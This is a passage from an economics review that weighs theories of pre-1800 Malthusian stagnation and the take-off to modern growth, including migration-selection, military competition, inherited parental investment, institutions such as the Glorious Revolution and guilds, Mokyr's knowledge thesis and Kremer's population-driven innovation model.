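Two villages with free and instant movement are a poor model of the world, so Wu also simulated a square grid of 100 regions. Each step represented a decade, in which subsistence productivity tended to grow by 0.5% and luxury productivity by 1%, both with random changes of about 5%. People moved slowly and only to neighbouring regions. If a neighbouring region was twice as rich, roughly 1% of people moved there in a typical year.

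In runs without migration, average welfare rose about tenfold over 10,000 years. When migrants moved and their methods displaced local ones, the upward trend disappeared, and the richest region was never more than twice as well off as the poorest. Technology advanced faster in these runs than in those without migration, because people carried discoveries around, but population grew faster too. Welfare still stagnated when Wu made people ten times more reluctant to move.

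Those results assume that newcomers' methods displace better local ones, so that technology can regress. Wu concedes that this assumption is unreasonable for peaceful migration and defends it mainly for conquest. His example is the volcanic cement used in Roman baths and aqueducts. Europeans stopped making it after the empire fell and relearned how only in the thirteenth century.

Wu therefore ran a second version in which people copy only methods better than their own. Selection still favours bread, because places with better looms attract migrants while places with better ploughs send them out. But the selection is weaker, and average welfare rises slowly for about 20,000 years before levelling off. Wu counts this as stagnation in the long run. Farming is only about half that old, however, so peaceful migration with this kind of copying would have left living standards rising throughout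 the history of agriculture, which is the period that needs explaining. To explain stagnation in that period, the theory relies heavily on conquest or some other way of losing knowledge.

Selection in Wu's equations also depends only on how much regions differ, not on how many luxuries people have. So if *g* is below the threshold, luxuries shrink towards zero instead of staying constant. Wu prevents this by assuming that luxury productivity grows faster whenever luxuries become very scarce, which he says seems ad hoc but works against his hypothesis. The assumption does make growth easier, but it also sets the floor at which living standards settle, which is part of the balance he set out to explain. When he tripled the growth of subsistence productivity midway through a run, luxury productivity quickly sped up to match, probably largely because of this floor.

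### Barley, cities and conquest

There is better evidence for the division into two goods than for the selection. In earlier work on England in the three centuries before 1800, Wu replaced the usual real wage with the amount of particular goods that a wage could buy. Cheaper arable crops raised population growth considerably, while cheaper meat, wool and dairy products barely affected it. Almost all of the effect of arable crops came from barley and oats, which the poor ate, and little came from wheat. Barley and oats made up only about 10% of the economy, so by this measure nine-tenths of English output was relative luxuries.

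The exact split is somewhat uncertain, because a bad summer tends to raise the price of every grain, which makes it hard to separate the effect of oats from that of wheat. But evidence from the crops that Europeans brought back from the Americas supports the same conclusion. Wu cites estimates that potatoes account for about a quarter of Old World population growth between 1700 and 1900, and that maize accounts for 18% of China's population growth between 1776 and 1910 but had no significant effect on economic growth there. Tea, coffee and sugar, on the other hand, had raised English welfare by the equivalent of at least 16% of income by the end of the eighteenth century.

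Wu's main evidence for biased migration is that European cities could not replace their inhabitants through births. Between 1600 and 1650, deaths in northern European cities exceeded births by 0.33% of the urban population a year. The cities still grew by 0.32% a year, because migrants equal to 0.65% of their population arrived annually. In the 1881 census of England and Wales, most industrial counties had more residents than people born there, while most agricultural counties had fewer.

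People clearly moved from places rich in food to places rich in other goods, but it is less clear that this made them poorer in the long run. City dwellers died mostly of infectious disease, which Wu can fit into his model only by counting hygiene as a subsistence good. Voigtländer and Voth found that cities in China were no deadlier than the countryside, so higher urban mortality was not universal. A ploughman's son who moved to Antwerp to become a weaver also learned the city's trade instead of spreading his own. Migration can suppress luxuries only if newcomers change the places they move to more than those places change them, and neither the death rates nor the census shows that they did.

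Conquest fits the theory better. Song China had textile machinery comparable to eighteenth-century European designs, and its furnaces made as much iron as all of Europe would in 1700. The Jurchens, a people from the north-east, took its northern half in the twelfth century, and the Mongols later conquered the Jurchens and then the remaining Song territory. Wu blames Mongol rule and the early Ming emperors who followed it for binding people to fixed occupations and discouraging trade. Rulers who feared invasion also suppressed luxury in their own states. In the fourth century BC, the Chinese kingdom of Qin punished commerce, rewarded farming and restricted entertainment, and it later conquered its six rivals.

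These cases are striking, but Wu selected them, and a few conquests cannot show that poorer and more austere societies won often enough to hold back the whole world. Rome itself was rich when it conquered much of Europe. Wu relies on cities because, as he acknowledges, data on migration between large regions hardly exist. He also calls the theory "a tautology", which he regards as a strength, because he defines luxuries as goods that help individuals at the expense of their group, and groups compete. But the definition implies only that competition works against luxuries. Whether competition was strong enough to stop them growing depends on the size of *σ*, the amount of migration and what migrants taught their hosts.

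If Wu is right, growth could begin when ideas no longer had to travel with people. Printing made this possible, and cheaper trade let people buy another region's goods instead of moving there. Luxuries also became cheaper relative to food and fuel in north-western Europe between 1500 and 1800, which suggests that *g* had risen. Wu also says that European growth became less volatile (*σ* fell), but his evidence is from the nineteenth century, which is too late to explain the start of the Industrial Revolution.

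### Circuses and swords

One could also solve Wu's puzzle by denying that luxuries stagnated, and Wu helped to develop this alternative too. With a similar two-good model, Dutta, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Entertaining Malthus*, argue that living standards varied much more before 1800 than economists used to think, and that it is a mistake to start by assuming long-run stagnation. The abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014), calls the two goods bread and circuses. It traces the belief in flat incomes largely to historical measures of food production, which would miss any growth in circuses.

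The slow rise of English and Dutch incomes and the flat record of heights both fit this view. If luxury productivity grew a little faster than subsistence productivity, the Industrial Revolution was a large acceleration of an existing trend. However, Wu and his co-authors accept that European income per person did not recover from the fall of Rome until perhaps the eve of the Industrial Revolution. A steady difference in productivity growth cannot explain a loss that lasted more than a thousand years, so the theory would at least have to include the effects of invasions and collapsing states.

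Wu suggests that both papers could be right about different goods. Selection would suppress luxuries that everyone wants, because those attract migrants, but not luxuries that only one culture values, such as its own ceremonies. This may be true, but it makes the theory even harder to test, because unless researchers classify the luxuries in advance, they can attribute any that grew to local taste.

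In *Anti-Malthus*, Levine and Modica (2013) leave out migration and model societies that compete by force. The outcome depends on each society's free resources, the output left after paying for subsistence, incentives to work, transfers and the elite's share. A society can spend its free resources on jewellery or swords. People prefer jewellery, but societies that choose it eventually lose their land to those that choose swords.

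Competition among societies therefore favours a population of intermediate size rather than the largest possible one. If everyone lives at bare subsistence, nothing is left for weapons. A very small population has a large surplus per person but little in total. The strongest society keeps its population between these extremes with rules such as property requirements for marriage and severe punishment of births outside marriage.

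The earlier formula for diminishing returns makes the result more exact. If output is *A* × √(*TL*), where *T* is land and *L* is the number of people, and each person needs *b* to survive and reproduce, then free resources are

*A* × √(*TL*) − *bL*

These are greatest when output per person is exactly 2*b*, whatever the value of *A*. Better technology therefore ends up increasing only the population, as in the Malthusian model. But here military competition, not hunger, determines the population, and people produce twice what they need to survive.

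Levine and Modica treat this as a special case. They find it more plausible that extra people on the same land soon add almost nothing to output, in which case better technology eventually raises output per person. They also show that better technology can lower output per person first, and they interpret the arrival of farming this way. So their theory explains why societies could be well above subsistence more convincingly than why they stayed at one level. It also relies on a single measure of strength, although they acknowledge that seas and mountains protected weak societies.

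Levine and Modica disagree with Wu about which societies usually won. In Wu's account, crowded and poor societies overwhelm comfortable ones. Levine and Modica ask how farmers who starve if they leave the fields could resist well-fed invaders, and they think nomadic conquerors broke up societies without leaving durable institutions. They also cite work by the economist Jeffrey Ely, in which voluntary migration favours efficient institutions because people move to places that have them. Ely and Wu start from similar movements of people but reach opposite conclusions, largely because they differ on whether migrants adopt the ways of their new home or keep their old ones.

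### Parents who invested in their children

Galor and Moav (2002), in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, use selection to explain the end of stagnation. In their theory, the struggle for survival favoured human traits that also happened to promote growth. The important trait is how parents treat their children. Collins explains in *Economic growth and evolution* that the model contains two types of people. One type inherits a preference for having more children, and the other for giving their children more human capital (skills and education).

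In a poor society, parents who care less about having many children can leave more descendants, because income limits how many children survive. These parents educate their children, who earn more and as adults can afford both to educate their own children and to raise more of them than their neighbours do. Over many generations their type becomes more common. A more skilled population improves technology faster, and better technology raises the return on education. Eventually even parents of the other type find it worthwhile to educate their children and have fewer of them, and output begins to grow faster than population. Income then limits family size less tightly, and parents who prefer many children regain the advantage.

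A related model by Galor and the economist David Weil produces a take-off without any change in inherited traits, so this kind of explanation does not need selection. To show that selection played a role, we would need evidence that the traits spread, that they spread in time for the take-off, and that their spread contributed to it.

Selection could have worked fast enough to fit the theory. Suppose families that invest in their children start as 1% of the population and leave 5% more surviving children than others in each generation. They become half the population after about 94 generations, or roughly 2,400 years. With an advantage of 1%, it takes about 460 generations, or 11,500 years. But nobody has measured this advantage, and a modest change in it moves the take-off by about 9,000 years. The theory is therefore as consistent with an Industrial Revolution around AD 1 as with one in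 1800.

Clark's version, in *A Farewell to Alms*, covers only England and a shorter period. He studied wills from around 1600, which show what a man owned and which of his children were still alive. The richest men had about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There were not enough farms and workshops for all these children to be as rich as their fathers, so many moved down in society. Clark argues that they brought their families' habits with them, such as patience, hard work and skill with numbers, and that these habits spread until they were common throughout the population. He leaves open whether children acquired them through upbringing or genes.

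There were only about 20 generations between 1250 and 1800, but that could be enough for a moderate change in a trait such as patience. Suppose the richer half of couples raised 50% more surviving children than the poorer half, the correlation between patience and wealth was 0.3, and children inherited 40% of their parents' difference from the average in patience. By 1800 the average person would have been more patient than about 65% of people in 1250. These assumptions are illustrative and fairly favorable to Clark's argument. The calculation also doesn't establish whether such a shift could start an industrial revolution.

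The calculation depends most on the assumption that the rich left more descendants. Wills are a poor guide to this because they provide little information about people too poor to make one and may underrepresent people who never married. The economists David de la Croix, Eric Schneider and Jacob Weisdorf (2019), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, used family histories reconstructed from parish registers to include the unmarried and the childless. They found that rich couples with children had large families, but that the elite married less and more often had no children. Overall, the lower classes reproduced no less than the elite, and the middle classes had the most descendants. This seriously weakens Clark's claim about the richest families, though a version in which craftsmen and traders spread their habits could still be true.

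Galor and Moav's theory requires that parents who *chose* to invest more in each child left more descendants. The wills suggest only that wealth helped children survive, so they would not confirm the theory even if they were perfectly representative. Galor and the economist Marc Klemp came closer to testing the theory with genealogies of nearly half a million people in Quebec between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. They used the time from marriage to first birth to measure how easily a couple conceived. Couples who conceived fastest had the most children, but couples with moderate fertility had the most descendants several generations later.

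That is the pattern one would expect if smaller families could invest more in each child. But the time to a first birth mostly reflects biology and chance rather than what parents wanted. Quebec was also a frontier colony with plenty of land and a very fast-growing population, nearly the opposite of the crowded economy in which, according to the theory, selection took place. The study supports the claim that having too many children could reduce the number of later descendants, but it does not show that a taste for educating children was inherited or became more common.

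Genealogies cannot easily separate genes from culture either, because children usually get both from the same people, along with money, land and a trade. A family that stays literate for six generations may have passed on an aptitude for reading, or books and a belief that children should read them. Brown University's *New theory explains economic growth in terms of evolutionary biology* (2002) presented Galor and Moav's idea as a genetic theory and described an evolutionary leap in the human species. Yet their mechanism requires only that children resemble their parents, so it could also work through culture. Habits can spread much faster than genes because neighbours can copy them. But if a habit becomes common through copying, rather than because families with the habit have more descendants, the explanation is no longer selection among families.

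Later industrialisation is also hard to explain if slowly changing genes were the main obstacle to growth. South Korean incomes rose more than tenfold in the forty years after 1960, less than two generations. Clark could answer that copying an industrial revolution is easier than starting one, but North Koreans, who had the same ancestors and could have copied the same machines, remained poor.

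## Institutional explanations: insecure property, privilege and the organisation of knowledge

After 1945, North and South Koreans lived under different rules about who could own a business and keep what it earned. Many economists think such differences in institutions also explain why incomes stagnated before 1800. They use "institutions" to mean the rules of economic life, such as property law, limits on rulers and the terms on which people may enter a trade, and the organisations that enforce them.

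### Better rules, more people

In the one-good Malthusian model, better institutions do not make people richer in the long run. In Clark's example, a king who builds palaces ends up with fewer subjects, but they are no poorer than before. Similarly, a reform that made farms more productive would eventually increase only the population.

An institutional theory therefore has to be more specific. Bad institutions might have slowed technical progress, or institutions might have changed birth or death rates at a given income, or they might have changed the mix of goods, as Wu suggests Rome's courts and markets did.

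Most institutional theories are about technical progress, and they require institutions to have a very large effect on it. The European settler population in the Americas grew by about 2.5% a year, probably close to the fastest a preindustrial population could grow. If *α* is 0.5, productivity has to rise by more than 1.25% a year to guarantee that output grows faster than population. Productivity growth in early modern Europe is usually estimated at about 0.1% a year. Reforms would have had to speed up progress more than tenfold, unless population also began to respond less to income.

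### Kings who did not repay

The most famous institutional argument concerns England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William of Orange. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that the revolution made property secure by making the government's promises believable.

A ruler who has borrowed money is tempted not to repay it. In ordinary years he repays because he will want to borrow again. But when a war threatens his throne, future loans matter much less to him, and he may default or seize whatever wealth he can find. People who foresee this lend and invest less. A ruler's promises are therefore most credible when other people have the power to stop him from breaking them.

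The Stuart kings broke many promises. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders waited until 1628 to get it back. In 1640 his son's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London. The Stuarts also sold monopolies over existing trades such as soap and starch. For an established producer, such a monopoly could be worse than a 100% tax on profits, because he also lost the value of what he had already invested.

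After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament largely represented people with wealth to protect. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national output to about 40%. Yet the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731.

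Holland was borrowing at 4% around the time of the revolution. If 4% was the rate on a safe loan, people who lent to England at 14% acted as if its government had a 9% chance each year of never paying again. By the 1730s lenders no longer had this fear.

These figures are good evidence that lenders came to trust the government, but much weaker evidence that the revolution caused economic growth. The government spent much of the money on war with France. North and Weingast infer from the growth of banks and securities trading that private property became safer too, but almost no data on private interest rates survive from before 1688. They also acknowledge research suggesting that the French economy did about as well as the English one in the eighteenth century. They reply that France's performance could not last, since its unreformed finances led to bankruptcy and revolution. This is a better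 explanation of Britain's victories in war than of its living standards.

Critics also dispute the timing. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) summarises their argument that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. Cox proposes that a different set of constitutional reforms was important. The loan figures give the critics some support, since the first long-term loans after the revolution were expensive and Charles II had borrowed more than £1 million before he suspended payments in 1672.

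### Merchants who could pay for an army

North and Weingast say little about why Parliament had become strong enough to win. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *The Rise of Europe*, argue that Atlantic trade was decisive. After 1500, trade with the Americas and Asia, including the slave trade, enriched merchants outside the royal circle. Where the king was already fairly weak, these merchants used their profits to limit his power further.

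England's profits from Atlantic trade were small relative to its economy but large relative to the cost of a rebellion. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that these profits averaged perhaps £200,000 a year between 1601 and 1650. When Charles I recalled Parliament in 1640, he needed about £250,000 in the same prices to fight Scotland, enough to pay and equip some 12,000 soldiers for a year. In Portugal, by contrast, all spices from the East had to pass through the royal India House in Lisbon, so the trade strengthened the king instead of his opponents.

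The five main Atlantic traders (Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain) pulled ahead of the rest of western Europe. Between 1500 and 1850, the share of their people living in towns rose from 10.1% to 24.5%, while elsewhere it rose from 11.4% to 17%. Their income per person grew by more than 80% between 1500 and 1820, against just under 30% elsewhere. The income figures are Maddison's, which Acemoglu and his co-authors call educated guesses, so they rely mainly on the figures for town populations.

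Countries that were about to grow anyway may have been the ones that took up ocean trade, so Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replaced actual trade with the length of a country's Atlantic coastline relative to its land area. This measure also counts countries such as Ireland and Norway, which took little part in ocean trade. Countries with more coastline urbanised faster from 1700 onwards but showed no clear advantage in 1500. The measure accounts for 6.5 of the 12 percentage points by which urbanisation grew more in the Netherlands than in Italy.

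Growth cannot lengthen a coastline, so using the coastline largely rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation. But it does not show that the coast affected growth through politics. Trade with other continents was worth less than 4% of western Europe's output before 1800, so trading profits alone are unlikely to have produced the growth. However, Voigtländer and Voth later proposed that trade, towns and war raised incomes by spreading disease. This mechanism could also make countries with Atlantic ports richer and more urban, even if their kings lost no power.

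The comparison also depends on very few countries. Only Britain and the Netherlands had both a large Atlantic trade and a fairly weak monarchy. Without Britain, the extra urbanisation of the Atlantic traders by 1850 falls from 8.5 to 4.3 percentage points.

The scores for how tightly institutions constrained each ruler are another weak point. Acemoglu and his co-authors assigned most of the pre-1800 scores themselves, chiefly from a historical encyclopedia, and knowing which countries later became rich could have biased their judgement. They also had to make a second index for the protection of merchants, because Poland's nobles tightly constrained the king but did little for the towns, which shows that a weak king does not guarantee secure property for everyone else. The second index gave similar results.

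### Growth before the reforms

If political reform started growth, growth should have sped up afterwards. In van Zanden and Bolt's figures, Dutch income grew at a similar rate in each period they tested, even though the revolt against Habsburg rule began in the 1570s. The fastest English growth began in 1664, 24 years before the Glorious Revolution, and had slowed by 1707. Steinsson dates the start of the rise in English productivity to before the Civil War of the 1640s.

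Defenders of the institutional explanation can reply that England reformed in steps. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court that could override the ordinary courts, in 1641, and confirmed the end of feudal land tenure in 1660. Counting these earlier reforms makes the timing fit better, but it also makes 1688 less important, and some growth still came before any of them.

Institutions and growth probably influenced each other. Even in the Atlantic trade theory, merchants had to become rich before they could limit the king. Hough and Grier, in *England*, similarly look for the causes of the Glorious Revolution in an alliance between merchants and the navy that arose after 1600. The evidence therefore fits better with the claim that improved institutions helped sustain growth than with the claim that they started it.

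### Guilds

Established craftsmen and merchants, as well as kings, could keep others out of business. From the thirteenth century, anyone who wanted to practise a craft or trade in most European towns needed a licence from a guild, an association of the people already in that occupation. In *The Economics of Guilds* (2014), the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues that guilds existed mainly to enrich their members. Governments gave guilds legal monopolies and received part of the proceeds through fees, loans and help with tax collection.

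Courts and guilds enforced these privileges even against minor offenders. In 1742 a German town court jailed a villager's wife for selling nails from elsewhere after the local nailsmith complained. In 1781 the pinmakers' guild of a town in Normandy fined a worker five years' wages for leaving his job. Guilds also opposed inventions that threatened their members. Most European governments blocked imports of cheap ribbons woven on the multi-shuttle frame, which let one worker weave several ribbons at once.

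Guilds had a plausible economic purpose, however. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argues that their main function was to make training possible. An apprentice costs his master money at first, when he spoils materials and produces little. The master recovers this only if the apprentice stays once he has become useful. The apprentice risks spending years on menial work without learning the craft. A guild could make both keep their agreement. Epstein adds that journeymen (trained workers who were not yet masters) carried techniques from town to town, and that guild monopolies were often weak. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild.

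The Vienna figure weakens the case for guilds as well as the case against them. If two-thirds of masters worked outside the guilds, guilds could not exclude everyone, and membership was not essential for practising a craft. Ogilvie shows that guild training was often poor or absent. Fewer than a tenth of new masters in the Rouen ribbon-makers' guild had served a guild apprenticeship. More than half were masters' sons who had not served one, and another third had paid for special admission. In many trades, private contracts served the same purpose as guild rules.

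Epstein's last argument is that guilds survived for more than five centuries and disappeared because governments abolished them, not because better competitors drove them out. But an organisation can survive that long if it serves its members and the rulers who protect it, even if it harms everyone else. In England and the Low Countries, where governments protected guilds less after 1500, many did lose business to rural workshops. Ogilvie notes that the machines of the Industrial Revolution spread in towns without guilds, such as Manchester and Birmingham. Those towns were also close to coal or water power, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of guilds. Her comparison of precision instrument makers is more convincing because it stays within one industry. English makers led Europe after London's guilds stopped regulating them, while French makers still worked under limits on staff, output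 and methods.

Whether guilds helped or harmed technology depends partly on what would have replaced them. *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018) models an economy in which the young learn crafts from the old, and progress depends on how families, clans, guilds or markets organise apprenticeship. As a rough illustration, suppose we rank craftsmen by skill from 0 to 100. Boys who learn only from their fathers average 50. Boys who compare three randomly chosen masters and copy the best average 75, and with nine masters they average 90. A guild whose workers travelled could spread skills better than family workshops, but worse than an open market. In 1200 the alternative to a guild may often have been the family. By 1700 England had shown that a market could work, so Ogilvie's comparison is more relevant to the start of modern growth.

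Guilds could also have lowered living standards without slowing technical progress. They mostly made cloth, ribbons, mirrors and other manufactured goods, which are largely luxuries in Wu's sense. In his model, less efficient luxury production leaves people permanently worse off. But guilds could explain why luxuries stopped *growing* only if they also held back innovation for centuries. Epstein (2006) rejects the view that guilds and weak property rights in knowledge kept technical change before 1800 close to zero.

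### Knowing why a technique works

Secure property and open trades give people a reason to invent, but inventors may still run out of ideas. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that this happened before about 1700. He divides useful knowledge into two kinds, as The Statesman's *Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion, and Peter Howitt win 2025 Nobel Prize* (2025) explains. Propositional knowledge is knowledge of why something works, while prescriptive knowledge is the instructions for making it work, such as a recipe or a design.

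Canned food illustrates the difference. Around 1810 the French confectioner Nicolas Appert published a method of preserving food by sealing it in bottles and boiling them, without knowing that the heat killed microbes. A canner whose food spoiled could boil the next batch longer, but he could not work out which foods needed more heat or what else might preserve them. Once scientists understood microbes, the same knowledge improved canning, surgery and the water supply.

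Craftsmen who do not know why a technique works can still improve it by trial and error, but they eventually exhaust the obvious changes. Suppose a craft has 20 improvements within reach, and each one, once made, opens the way to *m* more on average. The total number of improvements is then

20/(1 − *m*)

if *m* is below 1. With *m* at 0.5, progress stops after 40 improvements, and with *m* at 0.9 it stops after 200. If *m* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. In these terms, Mokyr's claim is that *m* was too low before 1700 and that science then raised it. Science suggested new techniques, and better techniques gave scientists better instruments and new puzzles. The steam engine of 1712, for example, used the pressure of the atmosphere, which scientists had discovered in the 1640s.

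In Mokyr's account, earlier bursts of invention ended when craftsmen ran out of improvements. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, describes a different pattern, in which war, epidemics and natural disasters wiped out the gains within a few generations. The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different remedies. A long peace could have been enough to preserve the gains if disasters were the problem, whereas Mokyr's account implies that even a peaceful society would have stagnated.

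TEK's *The 2025 Nobel laureates in economics* lists Mokyr's three conditions for Britain's breakthrough. Science had to be combined with practical know-how, the country needed plenty of talented people, and its customs and rules had to allow change. Inventors need skilled mechanics to build their machines and protection from people whose livelihoods the machines threaten.

The main difficulty is that some of the most important early inventions used little science. A good carpenter of 1600 could probably have understood the spinning jenny, the hand-powered machine of the 1760s that spun many threads at once. Mokyr can attribute such machines to Britain's mechanics, but then the link with science better explains why growth continued in the nineteenth century than why it began in the eighteenth. The choice of cases is also a problem, because it is easy to look at the first industrial country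 and find conditions that seem necessary. France also had excellent scientists. Nobody has measured anything like *m* across countries and centuries to show that it crossed a threshold when and where the theory requires.

Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) credits him with identifying "the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction", the process in which new products replace old ones. Aghion and Howitt set out a mathematical model of this process in 1992, according to the Irish Examiner's *Nobel economics prize goes to trio for innovation-driven economic growth studies* (2025).

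In that kind of model, a firm invests in research to win a profitable position that it will later lose to a better product. If the position earns *π* a year, the interest rate is *r*, and the yearly chance of losing the position is *λ*, an innovation is worth

*π*/(*r* + *λ*)

With both *r* and *λ* at 5%, this is ten years' profit, but it falls to four if *λ* rises to 20%. Established producers therefore gain a great deal from anything that keeps rivals out, which is one reason guilds fought new techniques.

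By the same formula, the Glorious Revolution could have encouraged invention by lowering interest rates. If *λ* is 5%, a fall in the interest rate from 14% to 3% raises the value of an innovation from about five years' profit to more than twelve. But inventors did not borrow on the same terms as the government, and much of what they borrowed or earned went into copying existing machines. The simple model also leaves out land and any response of population to income, so it cannot explain why earlier progress had produced more people instead of higher incomes.

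## The view that modern growth was bound to come

Before 1800, better techniques mostly led to larger populations rather than higher incomes. But if more people meant more inventions, the population growth that kept incomes down also sped up technical progress. Eventually, progress would have become too fast for population growth to keep incomes down. On this view, Malthusian stagnation brought about its own end, and institutions and luck affected only when and where this happened.

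### More people, more ideas

The argument starts from a peculiarity of ideas. Two farmers cannot plough with the same ox at once, but any number of them can use the same crop rotation, and inventing it costs no more if a million farmers adopt it than if ten do. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, adds this to the Malthusian model. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. If *q* is one person's contribution to yearly productivity growth, *L* people make productivity grow at the rate

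*g* = *q* × *L*

In the Malthusian model, productivity growth of *g* leads to population growth of *g*/*α*, where *α* again expresses how much land matters. Population therefore grows at the rate

*n* = (*q*/*α*) × *L*

This is much faster than exponential growth, in which the percentage rate stays constant and every doubling takes equally long. Here, when the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half the time. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next ones take 500, 250 and 125 years. After each doubling, the time left until 2,000 years after the start equals the length of that doubling. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into those 2,000 years, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. This is called hyperbolic growth. The time left at any moment is *α*/(*qL*), or one divided by the current growth rate.

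Population growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to productivity instead of a fixed percentage, so that it matters less as technology improves. Kremer shows that if *α* is one third, the population growth rate then rises with the two-thirds power of population. Each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 2.7 times as long as the first.

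### Friday, 13 November 2026

Three members of an electrical engineering department found this pattern in the data decades before Kremer explained it. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* the date. The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. They had no economic model. They argued only that people can communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature instead of competing for food like fruit flies in a bottle. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, and Napoleon to within 30.

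Von Foerster and his colleagues were partly joking about "doomsday". They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that they never expected the catastrophe and wanted to show that society would need some way to regulate its population.

The formula predicted the world's population fairly well for about three decades. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) dates the formula's failure to the 1990s. For 2020 the formula gives 27 billion, when there were fewer than 8 billion. On 13 November 2026 the world's population was about 8.2 billion and growing by 0.8% to 0.9% a year, less than half the rate of the 1960s. Von Foerster and his co-authors had proposed holding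 the average family to slightly more than two children, which is roughly the world average now, mostly because parents chose to have families of that size.

### Kremer's two tests

Kremer tested the loop on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. He compared the population at the start of each period with its growth rate during the period. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth 0.524 percentage points higher (standard error 0.026). The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

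The next table compares growth rates calculated from Kremer's line with the growth that followed each date. All but the last row use his population data.

| Date | Population (billions) | Growth implied by the line | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 0.17 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1300 | 0.36 | 0.19% | −0.03% |
| 1500 | 0.43 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
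| 1980 | 4.45 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2026 | 8.2 | 4.3% | 0.8–0.9% |

The line misses the 1300 figure because of the Black Death, and the figures after 1970 because people were becoming richer and having fewer children. It fits remarkably well for such a simple model, although many of the early figures are guesses and the modern ones strongly influence the slope.

Kremer's other test compares regions, because a correlation over time cannot show that population caused the inventions when both were rising anyway. After about 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster.

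| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density calculated from Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | not calculated |

By 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farms and calendars, then Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers, and then Tasmania. Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders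 Island included.

These odds exaggerate the strength of the evidence. They are calculated as if every order were equally likely, but larger landmasses also had more kinds of wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention. The comparison between Tasmania and mainland Australia is more convincing, because neither had farming and they shared the same technology until the sea divided them. But the mainland's advantage might come from its variety of peoples and landscapes as well as its larger population.

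The calculated densities add little. To reach the Old World's actual density, Kremer needs population growth to respond to population about six times as strongly as in his regression. He attributes part of this gap to the early population figures, which may be too low. The result is also extremely sensitive to those figures. His equation implies that if the Old World had started with 1% fewer people, it would have had about 160 million in 1500 instead of 407 million. With 1% more, its population would have become infinite in the fifteenth century.

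### How population stopped absorbing the gains

In the simplest version of the loop, population adjusts instantly, so people never become richer. Kremer gets modern growth by letting population take time to respond, so that faster population growth requires higher income. With the earlier rule for population growth and a response of 0.06, population growth of 0.25% a year, as after 1500, requires income about 4% above its zero-growth level. Growth of 2% a year, as in the 1960s, requires income about 40% above that level. Income therefore rises slowly as long as progress accelerates, rather than rising only once as it would with steady progress.

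However, women can bear only so many children, so population growth has a ceiling, and accelerating progress eventually outpaces it. Kremer adds that at high incomes, births fall as people get richer. This is part of the demographic transition, the change from high to low birth and death rates. Once it begins, each gain in productivity raises income per person, which lowers births further.

Kremer took the fall in births from other research. Galor and Weil explained it in their 2000 model, the foundation of what Galor calls unified growth theory. In their model, education is valuable mainly because it helps people cope with change. A weaver who uses the same loom as his grandfather can learn everything he needs at home, but if looms change every few years, a weaver who can read and calculate has an advantage. The return to education therefore depends on how fast technology is improving, not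 on how advanced it already is.

Parents in the model have limited time, which they divide between earning a living and raising children. Some invented numbers show how their choices change:

- **Poverty.** A couple has 75 hours a week and would like to spend 30 of them on children. But wages are so low that they must work 63 hours to feed themselves. This leaves 12 hours. If each child takes six, they can raise two children.
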